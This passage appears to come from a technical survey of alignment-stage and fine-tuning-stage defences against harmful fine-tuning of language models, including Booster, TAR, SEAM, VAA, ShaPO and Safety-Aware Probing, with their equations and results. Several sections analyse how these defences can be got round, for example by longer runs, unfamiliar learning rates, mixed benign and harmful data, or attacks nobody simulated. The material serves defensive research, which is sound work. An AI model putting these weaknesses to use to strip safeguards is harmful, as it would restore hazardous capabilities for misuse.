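SAM, AWP and Vaccine train against the change that most raises a loss the developer wants to keep low. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers instead moves the weights in a direction that lowers the harmful loss h, and the alignment loss f rises as a side effect. A developer with harmful examples can simulate this fine-tuning during alignment and adjust the model so that the fine-tuning achieves less. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a single step, while *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) simulates runs of 64 steps with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance).

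### Booster's simulated step

Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly lowers h, whereas fine-tuning on SST2 film reviews does not. Huang and colleagues, who also developed Vaccine, concluded from this contrast that a defence should limit how far each step on harmful data can lower h.

Booster adds that aim to ordinary alignment:

min over w of f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αĝ)]

Here ĝ is the harmful gradient ∇h(w) divided by its length, so w − αĝ is where the weights would be after a step of length α on harmful data. The bracket is the fall in harmful loss from that step, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that fall. Each training update has four steps.

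1. Compute ∇f(w) on a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers.
2. Compute ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers.
3. Move the weights temporarily to w − αĝ and compute the harmful gradient again on the same batch.
4. Return to w and descend: w ← w − η[∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αĝ))].

For small α, the bracket is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖. SAM's penalty has the same form, but SAM applies it to the loss the developer is trying to lower, while Booster applies it to the loss the attacker is trying to lower. The bracket is still a kind of worst case, because to first order no other step of length α lowers h more.

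Like SAM, Booster also ignores that ĝ depends on w. The resulting error grows as the harmful gradient shrinks, and the training is meant to shrink that gradient.

### Why a flat harmful loss is not a high one

Suppose the harmful loss h has curvature 5 along its gradient and α is 0.1. The simulated step then lowers h by 0.1‖∇h‖ − ½ × 5 × 0.1². With a gradient of length 2, h falls by 0.2 − 0.025 = 0.175. If training cuts the length to 0.5, h falls by 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025, one-seventh as much. The attacker's step still lowers h, however, and the attacker can take more steps.

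The simulated step has a fixed length, but the length of a real step depends on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, a shorter gradient also shortens the step, so cutting the gradient to a quarter of its length cuts the fall in loss to about a sixteenth. AdamW rescales the gradient, which largely removes the reduction in step length when all the data are harmful. But when most of a batch is benign, a small harmful gradient contributes little to the total, and rescaling doesn't change its share. Booster should therefore work best when harmful examples are a small part of the user's data, and less well against an attacker who trains only on harmful data.

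Minimizing the bracketed term does not require h to be high. The gradient is also zero at a minimum of h, where the model readily gives harmful answers, and only the alignment loss keeps training away from such a point. In Huang and colleagues' measurements over 10,000 alignment steps, ordinary alignment raised h from 1.582 to 3.920, while Booster raised it only to 1.736, although both brought f below 0.02. A loss of 1.736 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for each token of a harmful answer, compared with 2% at a loss of 3.920. A model with the lower loss can still refuse reliably, because a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, while h averages over the whole answer.

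Huang and colleagues call this result strange and conjecture that the penalty changes how lowering the alignment loss affects the harmful loss. A simpler explanation may be that raising h a lot tends to put the weights on a steep slope, and Booster penalises steep slopes. Their fine-tuning runs fit this explanation. With 10% harmful data, the ordinarily aligned model's harmful loss started higher than Booster's but fell much faster, and after 2,000 steps it was well below Booster's.

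### How far Booster slows harmful fine-tuning

The experiments used 5,000 alignment examples and 5,000 harmful ones, both derived from BeaverTails, with λ = 5 and α = 0.1. After alignment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA for 20 epochs, by default on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and measured the harmful score on 1,000 unseen prompts. The table gives results for Llama2-7B on SST2. RepNoise, another alignment-stage defence, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise.

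| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

Averaged over the five shares, Booster's harmful score was 17.26 points below Vaccine's and 20.08 below RepNoise's. Its task accuracy averaged 93.0%, compared with 90.4% for ordinary alignment. With 10% harmful data, Booster also lowered the harmful score on two newer models, from 64.3 to 11.2 for Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 for Qwen2-7B.

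Booster gave less protection in longer fine-tuning runs. With the harmful share fixed at 10%, its harmful score rose from 8.3 with 1,000 user examples to 33.6 with 2,000 and 50.9 with 2,500. The last run took 5,000 steps, compared with 2,000 by default. Booster also helped little when the user's data came from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The harmful score there was 36.7, compared with 40.7 for ordinary alignment. This may be partly because the run lasted 100 epochs, or about 7,000 steps, but instruction data may also train compliance more directly than film reviews do. With Lisa, a defence that repeatedly returns to safety data during the user's fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval score was 14.3.

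Booster's results depend heavily on the step size α. The harmful score was 4.7 with α = 0.01 and 8.3 with 0.1, but 72.4 with 0.5, far worse than with no defence. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a long step no longer resembles real harmful training. The earlier example suggests a more specific fault. With curvature 5, a gradient of length 0.5 and α = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375. The simulated step overshoots the bottom of the valley and ends at a higher harmful loss than it started from, so the objective rewards weights in a sharp valley of h, even if h is low there.

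The results for λ support this account. To first order, only the product λα should matter. Yet λ = 20 with α = 0.1, a product of 2, gave a harmful score of 5.2, while λ = 5 with α = 0.5, a product of 2.5, gave 72.4. A longer step must therefore weaken the defense independently of the product. A very large λ also failed, with a score of 77.2 at λ = 100.

Fifty harmful examples were enough to simulate the attack, but with 20 or fewer the harmful score was 54.0 or higher. With the full 5,000 examples the score was 4.0, although what appears to be the same default setting scored 8.3 in the main results. If the settings are the same, scores can vary by several points by chance. That is too little to explain Booster's lead over Vaccine, but enough to make the comparison between α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 uncertain.

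Alignment took 1.86 hours with Booster, compared with 1.06 for Vaccine and 0.54 for ordinary alignment. Booster also used about 8.5 GB more memory than ordinary alignment. The provider must choose λ and α before it knows what users will train on, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best values differ between tasks.

### Antibody and VaccineBooster

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, arrive at nearly the same training rule by asking for flatness directly. They define the sharpness of the harmful loss as

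s(w) = h(w) − min over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of h(w + ε)

This mirrors the sharpness in SAM, but uses the largest fall in loss instead of the largest rise. Antibody looks for the weights with the lowest alignment loss among those that minimise s. It approximates the inner minimum with one normalised step down the harmful gradient, which turns s into the bracketed term in Booster's objective.

Antibody departs from Booster in how it sets λ. It recomputes the weight at every step:

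λ = max(0, ξ − ∇s·∇f/‖∇s‖²)

where ξ is a small positive number. Suppose ξ is 0.1 and ∇s is (1, 0). If ∇f is (0.5, 1), an ordinary alignment step already reduces the sharpness, and λ is zero. If ∇f is (−0.5, 1), the same step would increase it. Then λ is 0.6, and the model descends along (0.1, 1), which lowers both quantities. The rule adds only as much of the sharpness gradient as it needs to keep the sharpness falling, and with a constant λ it reduces to Booster.

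Nguyen and colleagues expect the alignment loss to keep the harmful loss high. Booster's measurements give reason to doubt this, because f fell nearly to zero under almost the same objective while h hardly rose. The adaptive weight could change that balance, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Their explanation of the protection also applies mainly to the start of fine-tuning, when harmful gradients are small because the model is in a flat region. For the rest of the user's run, Antibody adds a second mechanism that gives less weight to suspicious examples.

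Vaccine protects activations on alignment prompts, while Booster protects the response to harmful gradients, so it makes sense to combine them. Huang and colleagues tested the combination with only 500 alignment examples. Averaged over five sizes of user dataset, the harmful score was 62.1 with Vaccine, 45.1 with Booster and 41.2 with both. With 2,500 user examples, the harmful score with both was still 68.7.

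Akram and colleagues call their version of the combination VaccineBooster. They compared it with each of its two parts by attacking Llama-2-7B with 500 harmful examples and no benign ones.

| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine part only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster part only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

They read these figures as a possible trade-off, in which perturbing activations makes the content safer and Booster's term preserves refusals. The evidence is very thin because each figure comes from one run on ten prompts. The gap between 50% and 20% is only three answers, and they report that it is not statistically significant. When they repeated the VaccineBooster run with the same settings, the model kept 40% of its refusals.

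Akram and colleagues also used λ = 0.001, one five-thousandth of Booster's default, so the Booster part may have had almost no effect. The refusal rate stayed between 30% and 40%, with no trend, as they varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. They did not include an undefended model for comparison, which would have shown whether the Booster part differed from ordinary alignment.

### TAR's simulated attacks

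Tamirisa and colleagues address a harder problem, in which the attacker has the weights of an open-weight model and can change them freely, limited only by having far less computing power than pre-training required. The researchers mainly try to keep hazardous knowledge out of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but also try to preserve its refusals.

For hazardous knowledge, TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to withstand tampering. This safeguard trains the model so that its activations on each token of a forget text point towards a fixed random vector assigned to that token. The second phase makes the safeguard durable by including a simulated attack in each update.

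1. Copy the current weights w and fine-tune the copy for 64 AdamW steps, usually on forget texts.
2. At intervals along the run, such as every fourth step, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss T at the copy's weights, on a batch that the simulated attacker has not seen.
3. Average these gradients and discard the copy.
4. Add the gradient of a retain loss R at w, and update w with the weighted sum.

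If ε_a(w) is the displacement that attack a produces when it starts from w, the objective is

min over w of λ E[T(w + ε_a(w))] + R(w)

where E averages over the simulated attacks. The retain loss combines ordinary next-token loss on general text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text away from those of the initially safeguarded model. For biosecurity, the simulated attackers used two forget datasets and a sequence that started with ordinary text and switched to forget texts partway through, each at two learning rates.

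#### The choice of outer loss

An obvious choice for T, the negative of the attacker's own loss, failed. It was meant to raise the loss the attacker ends with, but the model learned to make that loss shoot up in the first few steps, after which it quickly fell again. Huang and colleagues tried a similar objective while developing Booster, and their model tended to collapse into repeating a single word.

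TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, is highest when every token is equally likely. For Llama 3, which has about 128,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.8. While the predictions stay close to uniform, the attacker's loss also stays near 11.8, whatever the correct token is. Because entropy has a maximum, driving the loss to an extreme at one early step does not improve the training objective, and over 750 updates the model learned to resist the attack throughout the simulated run.

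For refusals, T is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which is low when the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The model should still prefer the refusal after simulated training on harmful answers. T does not directly measure how fast the attacker's loss falls.

#### The first-order approximation

The displacement ε_a(w) depends on w through all 64 steps of the attack, and differentiating through them would require second derivatives for eight billion weights. TAR instead treats the displacement as a constant, so it computes the gradient of T at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights w.

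SAM and Booster make the same approximation for a single short step, where the error is small, but over a long run the error can be large. For example, if an attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate 0.01 along a direction in which the harmful loss has curvature 5, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.95. If the defender moves the starting weights along this direction, only 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, of that move remains after 64 steps. The exact gradient would include this factor, but TAR's update omits it, as if the whole move survived. TAR therefore overestimates the effect of a change most when an attacker can most easily undo it. The case for the approximation is that it worked in the experiments.

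### How TAR resisted attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the models with 26 attacks on biosecurity and 24 each on chemical security and cybersecurity. The attacks varied in data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and a few used LoRA. Most had not been simulated in training, and all ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table gives the average accuracy on the WMDP questions after all the attacks; random guessing would score 25%. LLMU, like RMU, is an unlearning method without tamper-resistance training. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects related to the hazard.

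| Subject | No safeguard | LLMU | RMU | TAR | General knowledge before attack, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The attacks restored most of the knowledge that LLMU and RMU had removed, but much less of the knowledge that TAR had removed. When the model had only the ordinary safeguard that TAR starts from, without the second phase, the attacks brought biosecurity accuracy back to 61.6%, so that safeguard doesn't explain the difference.

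Some attacks can still succeed when the average accuracy across attacks is low. If 21 of the 26 biosecurity attacks left accuracy at 28% and the other five restored it to 65%, the average would be about 35%, close to the reported figure. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR held against nearly all attacks but was less reliable against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates. Since an attacker can retry with other settings, the most successful attack is a better measure of security than the average.

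Protection also depended on which attacks the developer simulated. One test attack, which had broken earlier versions of the method, mixed phases of training on forget texts and on ordinary text. It restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% when the simulation included no related attack. Adding a related attack to the simulation reduced this to 29.7% and lowered the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses. It also suggests that an attack nobody has simulated may succeed.

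A later version corrected two faults in the first release. The general text in the retain loss had contained a lot of forget-set material, which left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. A bug had also made the test attacks use data orders that the simulated attacks had already used. With new orders, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps, but between 500 and 1,000 steps the outcome varied from run to run. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, with attacks that stop where the results begin to vary.

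#### What the protection costs

General knowledge fell by 10.6 points on average. For the biosecurity model, reducing the weight λ on the tamper-resistance loss from 4 to 1 left general knowledge at 62.5% instead of 54.7%, but raised accuracy on the hazardous questions after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. Many developers would accept about five points less protection in return for nearly eight points more general knowledge.

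TAR also requires a lot of computation. Training used eight A100 graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each. Its 750 updates included 48,000 simulated attacker steps on batches of 64 texts, in addition to the outer gradients. Booster computes about 30,000 gradients on batches of 10, and only for LoRA adapters.

Ordinary users can still fine-tune the model. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while accuracy on the hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR withstands an attack, the model is also left with low general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but acknowledge that a benign user whose data happened to include forget-set material would also end up with a poor model.

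#### Weaker results for refusals

After five attacks that trained on 541 harmful conversations for ten epochs, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the original model. These rates come from HarmBench, whose prompts are designed to get past refusals. Before any tampering, however, TAR more than doubled the attack success rate, from 14.7% to 31.4%, and lowered the score for conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

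The outer loss may explain the difference from the knowledge results. The entropy loss directly prevents the attacker's loss from falling, whereas the DPO loss only trains the model to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer on the developer's prompts. Refusal is also a smaller change to undo, since the model still has the knowledge it needs to comply. The refusal training was shorter too, at 100 updates, so these results don't isolate the cause.

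### One step or sixty-four

A single simulated step tests the harmful loss only near the current weights. Suppose the loss is flat within a distance of 0.1 from w and then falls steeply. With α = 0.1, Booster's bracketed term is zero, even though the attacker can lower the loss by moving slightly farther. The failed version of TAR had a similar weakness, since it resisted the attacker's first few steps but did little to resist later ones.

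The level stretch may be narrow in practice. Rank-32 LoRA adapters on three attention matrices in every layer of Llama2-7B have about 25 million parameters. One AdamW step at Booster's fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001 could move them a total distance of about 0.05, half the simulated distance α, and the default run takes 2,000 steps. Booster's good results with short runs must therefore come from effects that extend well beyond α, just as the effects of sharpness-aware unlearning extend beyond its small radius.

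TAR gives direct evidence that longer simulations help. Tamirisa and colleagues trained models with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. With longer inner loops, the attacker's loss stayed higher and dropped later. In one attack on a model trained with 64 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.1% for the correct token. Protection that lasts many times longer than the simulated runs is encouraging, but each simulated step adds computation to every update the developer makes, while an attacker has to do a longer run only once.

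These experiments don't show which method is better. Booster was tested against LoRA fine-tuning on mostly benign data and had to preserve refusals, a task on which TAR did poorly. The tests of TAR used concentrated training on hazardous texts, mostly with all weights trainable. Booster's single step may be enough for a fine-tuning service, where the provider controls the learning rate and the number of steps. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, which is the reason to spend more compute on a longer simulation.

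### SEAM and deliberate loss of ability

TAR's models tended to lose general ability when they withstood an attack. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that causes this loss deliberately. SEAM makes harmful training damage the model's general ability, rather than trying to stop the training from working, so an attacker who trains hard enough to remove the refusals is left with a useless model.

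Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on benign ones. A harmful step −ηg_h changes the benign loss by about −η g_h·g_b, so the benign loss rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions. SEAM therefore minimises their cosine similarity c as one term of its training objective. With gradients of length 1, c = −0.5 and η = 0.1, each harmful step raises the benign loss by about 0.05. A second term raises the harmful loss, so that the attack needs more steps and does more damage, and a third trains the model to refuse harmful prompts.

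The gradient of c involves second derivatives of both losses. SEAM estimates it from differences between gradients at nearby points, much as Booster does:

∇c ≈ (1/μ) [ (g_b(w + μ(ĝ_h − cĝ_b)) − g_b(w))/‖g_b‖ + (g_h(w + μ(ĝ_b − cĝ_h)) − g_h(w))/‖g_h‖ ]

where μ is a small step and the hats mark gradients scaled to length 1. A μ of 0.001 worked well. Much larger or smaller values made the estimate inaccurate, and either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the effect.

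Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama2-7B with 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 from Alpaca. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, a much smaller loss than TAR's, though TAR was measured on different tests and a different model. They then fine-tuned the SEAM model on 1,000 harmful examples at various learning rates. Harmfulness stayed low in the mild attacks, and at a learning rate of 0.0002 the general score fell below 30%. Without the cosine term, attacks left general ability largely intact, so the term appears to cause the collapse.

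The model collapses only when the training is concentrated on harmful data. After fine-tuning on a dataset that was 20% harmful and otherwise benign, SEAM had a harmfulness score of 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Its general score stayed at 50.8%, so its resistance must have come from something other than self-destruction, perhaps from the terms that raise the harmful loss and train refusals.

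An attacker may also be able to avoid the trap by training on both kinds of data. If the two gradients have length 1 and c = −0.5, a step along their sum lowers each loss half as fast as a step on that loss alone. Lowering both losses at once would be impossible only if the gradients were exactly opposite. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack with an added benign loss, but they leave to future work attacks designed specifically to preserve the model's ability.

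They count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% and the general score exceeds 30%, and say that none of the attacks in their main series met this standard. One attack did meet it in another test, where they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the remaining seven. At the lowest learning rate, 0.00002, the harmfulness score rose to 11.7%, well below the undefended model's 27.1%, and the general score was still 49.7%. At higher learning rates, the harmfulness score was at most 1.5%, and the general score fell from 47.7% at 0.00005 to 26.6% at 0.0002.

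## Choosing which examples, which weights and which stage to protect

Most of the defences described so far give every safety example equal weight and finish before the user's data arrive. Four later methods are more selective. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) gives extra training to the safety examples that fine-tuning erases most easily, and ShaPO perturbs only the neurons most closely tied to safety. Safety-Aware Probing changes the user's fine-tuning run, and Panacea changes the weights once more after that run. These last two methods need a provider who runs the fine-tuning, so a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot use them to control what others do with the weights.

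### Safety examples that fine-tuning erases first

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an aligned model and checked at intervals whether it answered each alignment prompt safely. They counted an example as forgotten if the model answered it safely at the start and harmfully at any later check. With 10% or 20% harmful data, the model forgot roughly twice as many examples as with clean data, but it forgot many of the same examples in every run. The overlap persisted when the user's task changed from film reviews to maths problems or news classification. The loss on forgotten examples was also more sensitive to changes in the aligned model's weights, which makes them natural candidates for weight-perturbation training.

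A provider cannot know in advance what users will upload, so VAA finds the vulnerable examples with a trial run. It fine-tunes an aligned model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful examples and puts every alignment example the model forgets at least once in the vulnerable group. The rest form a much larger "invulnerable" group. This split is crude, since it treats an example the model forgets at one check the same as one it forgets at every check. Chen and colleagues suggest a continuous measure for future work.

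### A sampler that favours the weaker group

Ordinary alignment minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. VAA instead concentrates on whichever group is doing worse. Let f_i be the alignment loss on group i. Each group has its own objective,

F_i(w) = (1 − λ) f_i(w) + λ f_i(w + ε_i)

where ε_i is a SAM step computed from that group's examples alone. During training λ rises from 0 to 1, which lets the model learn safe answers before it has to make them robust. The full problem is

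min over w of max over q of Σ q_i F_i(w)

where the q_i are sampling probabilities that add up to one. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game between the model, which lowers the loss, and a sampler, which looks for the group where it is highest. Each training step has four parts.

1. Draw group i with probability q_i and take a batch from it.
2. Compute ε_i from the gradient on that batch.
3. Multiply q_i by exp(η_q F_i/q_i), where η_q is a step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
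4. Update the weights with the gradient of F_i.

Dividing by q_i compensates for the sampler drawing some groups less often. Suppose both probabilities are 0.5, η_q is 0.1, and the objective is 2 for the vulnerable group and 0.5 for the other. Drawing the vulnerable group raises its probability to 60%, while drawing the other group raises that group's probability to only 52.5%. Over many steps, the sampler therefore shifts towards the vulnerable group until that group's loss falls.

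Chen and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B on 2,000 safe examples, then fine-tuned it on user data that was 10% harmful. They trained all the weights in both stages. The table gives the harmful score on each task.

| Method | Film reviews | News | Maths | Open-ended instructions | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 32.9 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 30.5 | 56.2% |
| RepNoise | 27.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 54.3% |
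| Vaccine | 27.7 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 55.0% |
| Booster | 25.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 56.2% |
| VAA | 20.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 56.8% |

VAA did best on every task without losing accuracy, although its lead over ordinary alignment on open-ended instructions was only 3.4 points. Much of its advantage was present even without harmful user data. On film reviews, VAA led by 10.8 points when the user data were clean (12.4 against 23.1) and by 13.5 points when they were 20% harmful. VAA may simply teach refusals more thoroughly, because its sampler more often selects examples that the model has learned poorly.

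In ablations on film reviews, the method without groups had a harmful score of 26.4, roughly midway between ordinary alignment and the full method's 20.0. If that version kept the weight perturbation, the perturbation and the grouping each contributed about half of the gain. Moving 10% of the examples to the wrong group raised the full method's score only to 21.1. Training on the vulnerable group alone gave 29.3, and training on the other group alone gave 34.0. Sampling the groups in inverse proportion to their frequency gave 28.6, which is worse than not grouping. The benefit seems to depend on adjusting the probabilities during training, not just on showing the model more vulnerable examples.

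Groups found with Llama2 also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where VAA lowered the harmful score after five epochs from 33.1 to 22.1. Chen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the same examples are vulnerable in different models. However, the ablation without groups was run on Llama2, so the perturbation may account for much of the gain on Qwen.

According to the VAA paper, VAA needs 1.5 times as many gradient computations as ordinary alignment, while Vaccine needs twice as many and Booster three times as many. VAA saves computation by perturbing the weights rarely at first and at every step only towards the end. The count excludes the trial run that forms the groups, though a provider could reuse those groups for several models. VAA is designed to protect fine-tuning services. A developer could also use it before publishing a model's weights, but the experiments do not include an attacker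 who chooses the training settings.

### Perturbing one neuron in a hundred

VAA perturbs all the weights. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* that this can constrain a model too much. SAM's penalty, ρ‖∇L‖, covers every weight, including those that mainly serve other abilities. Flattening the loss in all these directions could leave the model less able to handle prompts unlike its training data. Their method, ShaPO, therefore perturbs only a small set S of weights, which it selects before training.

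1. Train a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe responses by the activations of the model's last layer. The classifier's weights give a direction p.
2. Score every neuron. A neuron adds a fixed vector v_j, its value vector, to the activations whenever it is active, and its score is |v_j·p|.
3. Put the 1% of value vectors with the highest scores into S.

Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen this way, produced over 80% of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss, and perturbing the top 1% produced over 90%. If the gradient were spread evenly over the weights, a perturbation of the same length confined to 1% of them would produce only a tenth of the full rise (the square root of 0.01). One step in the selection is doubtful because it compares neurons in every layer with a direction learned at the last layer, and the same direction may represent different things in different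 layers.

ShaPO's objective is

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, with ε in S, of L(w + ε)

As in SAM, the inner step follows the gradient, but ShaPO uses only the part of the gradient within S. It then updates all the weights using the gradient at the perturbed point. To save time, ShaPO does this only every fifth step and trains normally in between.

The token-level version uses the DPO loss, which TAR also uses for refusals. It compares two responses to the same prompt, one marked as safer:

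L = −log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here a is the safer response and b is the other. The probabilities of a response under the current and the original model are π and π₀, and σ turns any number into a probability. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and Yang and colleagues worry that it may not reflect what the response means. The reward-level version therefore uses a separate reward model, which gives each response a safety score R. The target probability of preferring a is t = σ(10[R(a) − R(b)]), which is 73% for a score gap of 0.1 and 99% for a gap of 0.5. If p is the trained model's probability of preferring a, the loss is −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)].

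This loss makes the reward-level version insensitive to wrong labels whether or not it perturbs the weights. Swapping the two labels changes t to 1 − t and p to 1 − p, which leaves the loss unchanged. When Yang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the training labels, the reward-level version did best at every noise level, which they credit to the reward model. That reward model had been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the collection the training pairs came from, so the competing methods had less information.

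#### How much the selection adds

The experiments compared ShaPO with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and four DPO variants designed for unreliable preference data, using four models with 2.8 to 8 billion weights. On Llama-3-8B, one judge model classified 26.6% of responses as unsafe after DPO, 2.8% after token-level ShaPO and 1.1% after reward-level ShaPO. But Dr.DPO, the strongest of the variants, already reached 4.4% without any weight perturbation, and ShaPO's main results appear to build on it. The 1.1% figure is identical to one Yang and colleagues report elsewhere for ShaPO combined with Dr.DPO. In that comparison, the reward model alone lowered the share from 4.4% to 3.4%, and the perturbation lowered it to 1.1%.

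A more direct test of selectivity uses plain DPO on Llama-3-8B and changes only which weights the method perturbs. The table gives the percentage of responses that each of two judge models rated unsafe.

| Weights perturbed | Same dataset as in training | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 / 14.4 | 28.8 / 16.9 |
| Random selection | 26.9 / 14.3 | 28.6 / 16.9 |
| All | 25.6 / 13.0 | 26.8 / 15.1 |
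| Selected 1% | 27.3 / 13.9 | 26.3 / 14.1 |

Perturbing the selected neurons beat perturbing all the weights by 0.5 and 1.0 points on unfamiliar prompts, but was worse by 1.8 and 0.9 points on the training dataset. The direction of both differences fits the argument about excessive constraint, but the differences are small and could easily be chance. The clearer finding is that perturbing 1% of the neurons does about as well as perturbing all the weights, provided those neurons are not chosen at random.

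Using ShaPO's perturbation only at every fifth step saves less computation than one would expect. A second gradient at every fifth step should add about 20% to the training time of DPO. On Llama-3-8B, training took 46 minutes with DPO, 89 with token-level ShaPO and 99 with reward-level ShaPO. The published algorithm computes the perturbation at every step, even when it does not use it, which would explain the near doubling.

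ShaPO's main experiments test robustness to unfamiliar prompts and wrong labels, not to later fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also estimate how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. This distance is proportional to 1/√c, where c is the largest curvature within S. ShaPO lowered c to 6.2, from 15.0 with DPO, which would increase the distance by about 55% at equal loss. But the measured curvature covers only the selected neurons, and a user's fine-tuning can change all the others. ShaPO runs during alignment, so it could precede either a fine-tuning service or an open release, but these results give little reason to rely on it in either setting.

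### Steering the user's own training run

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, studied why harmless data can damage safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction in weight space in which training lowers the user's loss u with the harmful direction ∇(f − h), which raises the alignment loss f and lowers the harmful loss h. The cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.3 in many layers and epochs, which is high for vectors with so many dimensions. The harmful loss also fell, although the data contained nothing harmful.

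Safety-Aware Probing (SAP) tries to break this link while the provider runs the user's fine-tuning. Like Vaccine, it perturbs hidden activations and not the weights, but it does not look for the change that does most damage. Let d be a short step in the harmful direction, and v a set of changes added to the outputs of layers 11 to 20. The objective is

min over w of u(w; v*), where v* maximises u(w + d; v) − u(w; v)

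The bracketed difference is the amount by which the harmful step would raise the user's loss. SAP chooses activation changes that increase this amount, so that ordinary gradient descent on the user's task avoids the harmful direction. Suppose the user's loss falls by 0.5 for each unit that the weights move in the harmful direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update moves the weights 0.05 in that direction. If v reduces the fall to 0.1 per unit, the update moves them only 0.01.

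At each training step, SAP does the following.

1. Compute the harmful direction from a batch of harmful prompts with both safe and harmful answers.
2. Compute the gradient of the user's loss with respect to the activations, once at w + d and once at w. A multiple of the difference is v.
3. Add v to the activations, compute the gradient of the user's loss with respect to the weights, and update w.
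4. Discard v.

The finished model runs without v, so the method relies on v being small enough that an update computed with v still suits the model without it.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 2,000 user examples, and gave SAP 50 safe and 50 harmful answers. They compared SAP with methods that filter the user's data (SAFT), add safety examples (SafeInstr), return periodically to safety data (Lisa) or restrict the LoRA adapter to directions considered safe (SaLoRA). The table gives harmful scores.

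| Method | Clean Alpaca, average of three models | Alpaca with 25% harmful data, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| SAFT | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| SaLoRA | 30.6 | 38.1 |
| Lisa | 25.9 | 39.4 |
| SafeInstr | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| SAP | 23.1 | 29.1 |

Vaccine and Booster, adapted to this setting, scored 29.2 and 27.6 on the clean data. SAP and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 0.52 for the quality of answers on the user's task. The models trained with SAP also ended up safer than they had started, probably because its safe and harmful examples act as a little extra safety training. SafeInstr is therefore the most informative comparison, since it uses a similar number of safety examples in the simplest way, and SAP leads it by about three points in both columns. Adding SAP to Lisa lowered the score with 25% harmful data from 39.4 to 25.5, a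 larger improvement than SAP's lead over any competitor except ordinary fine-tuning.

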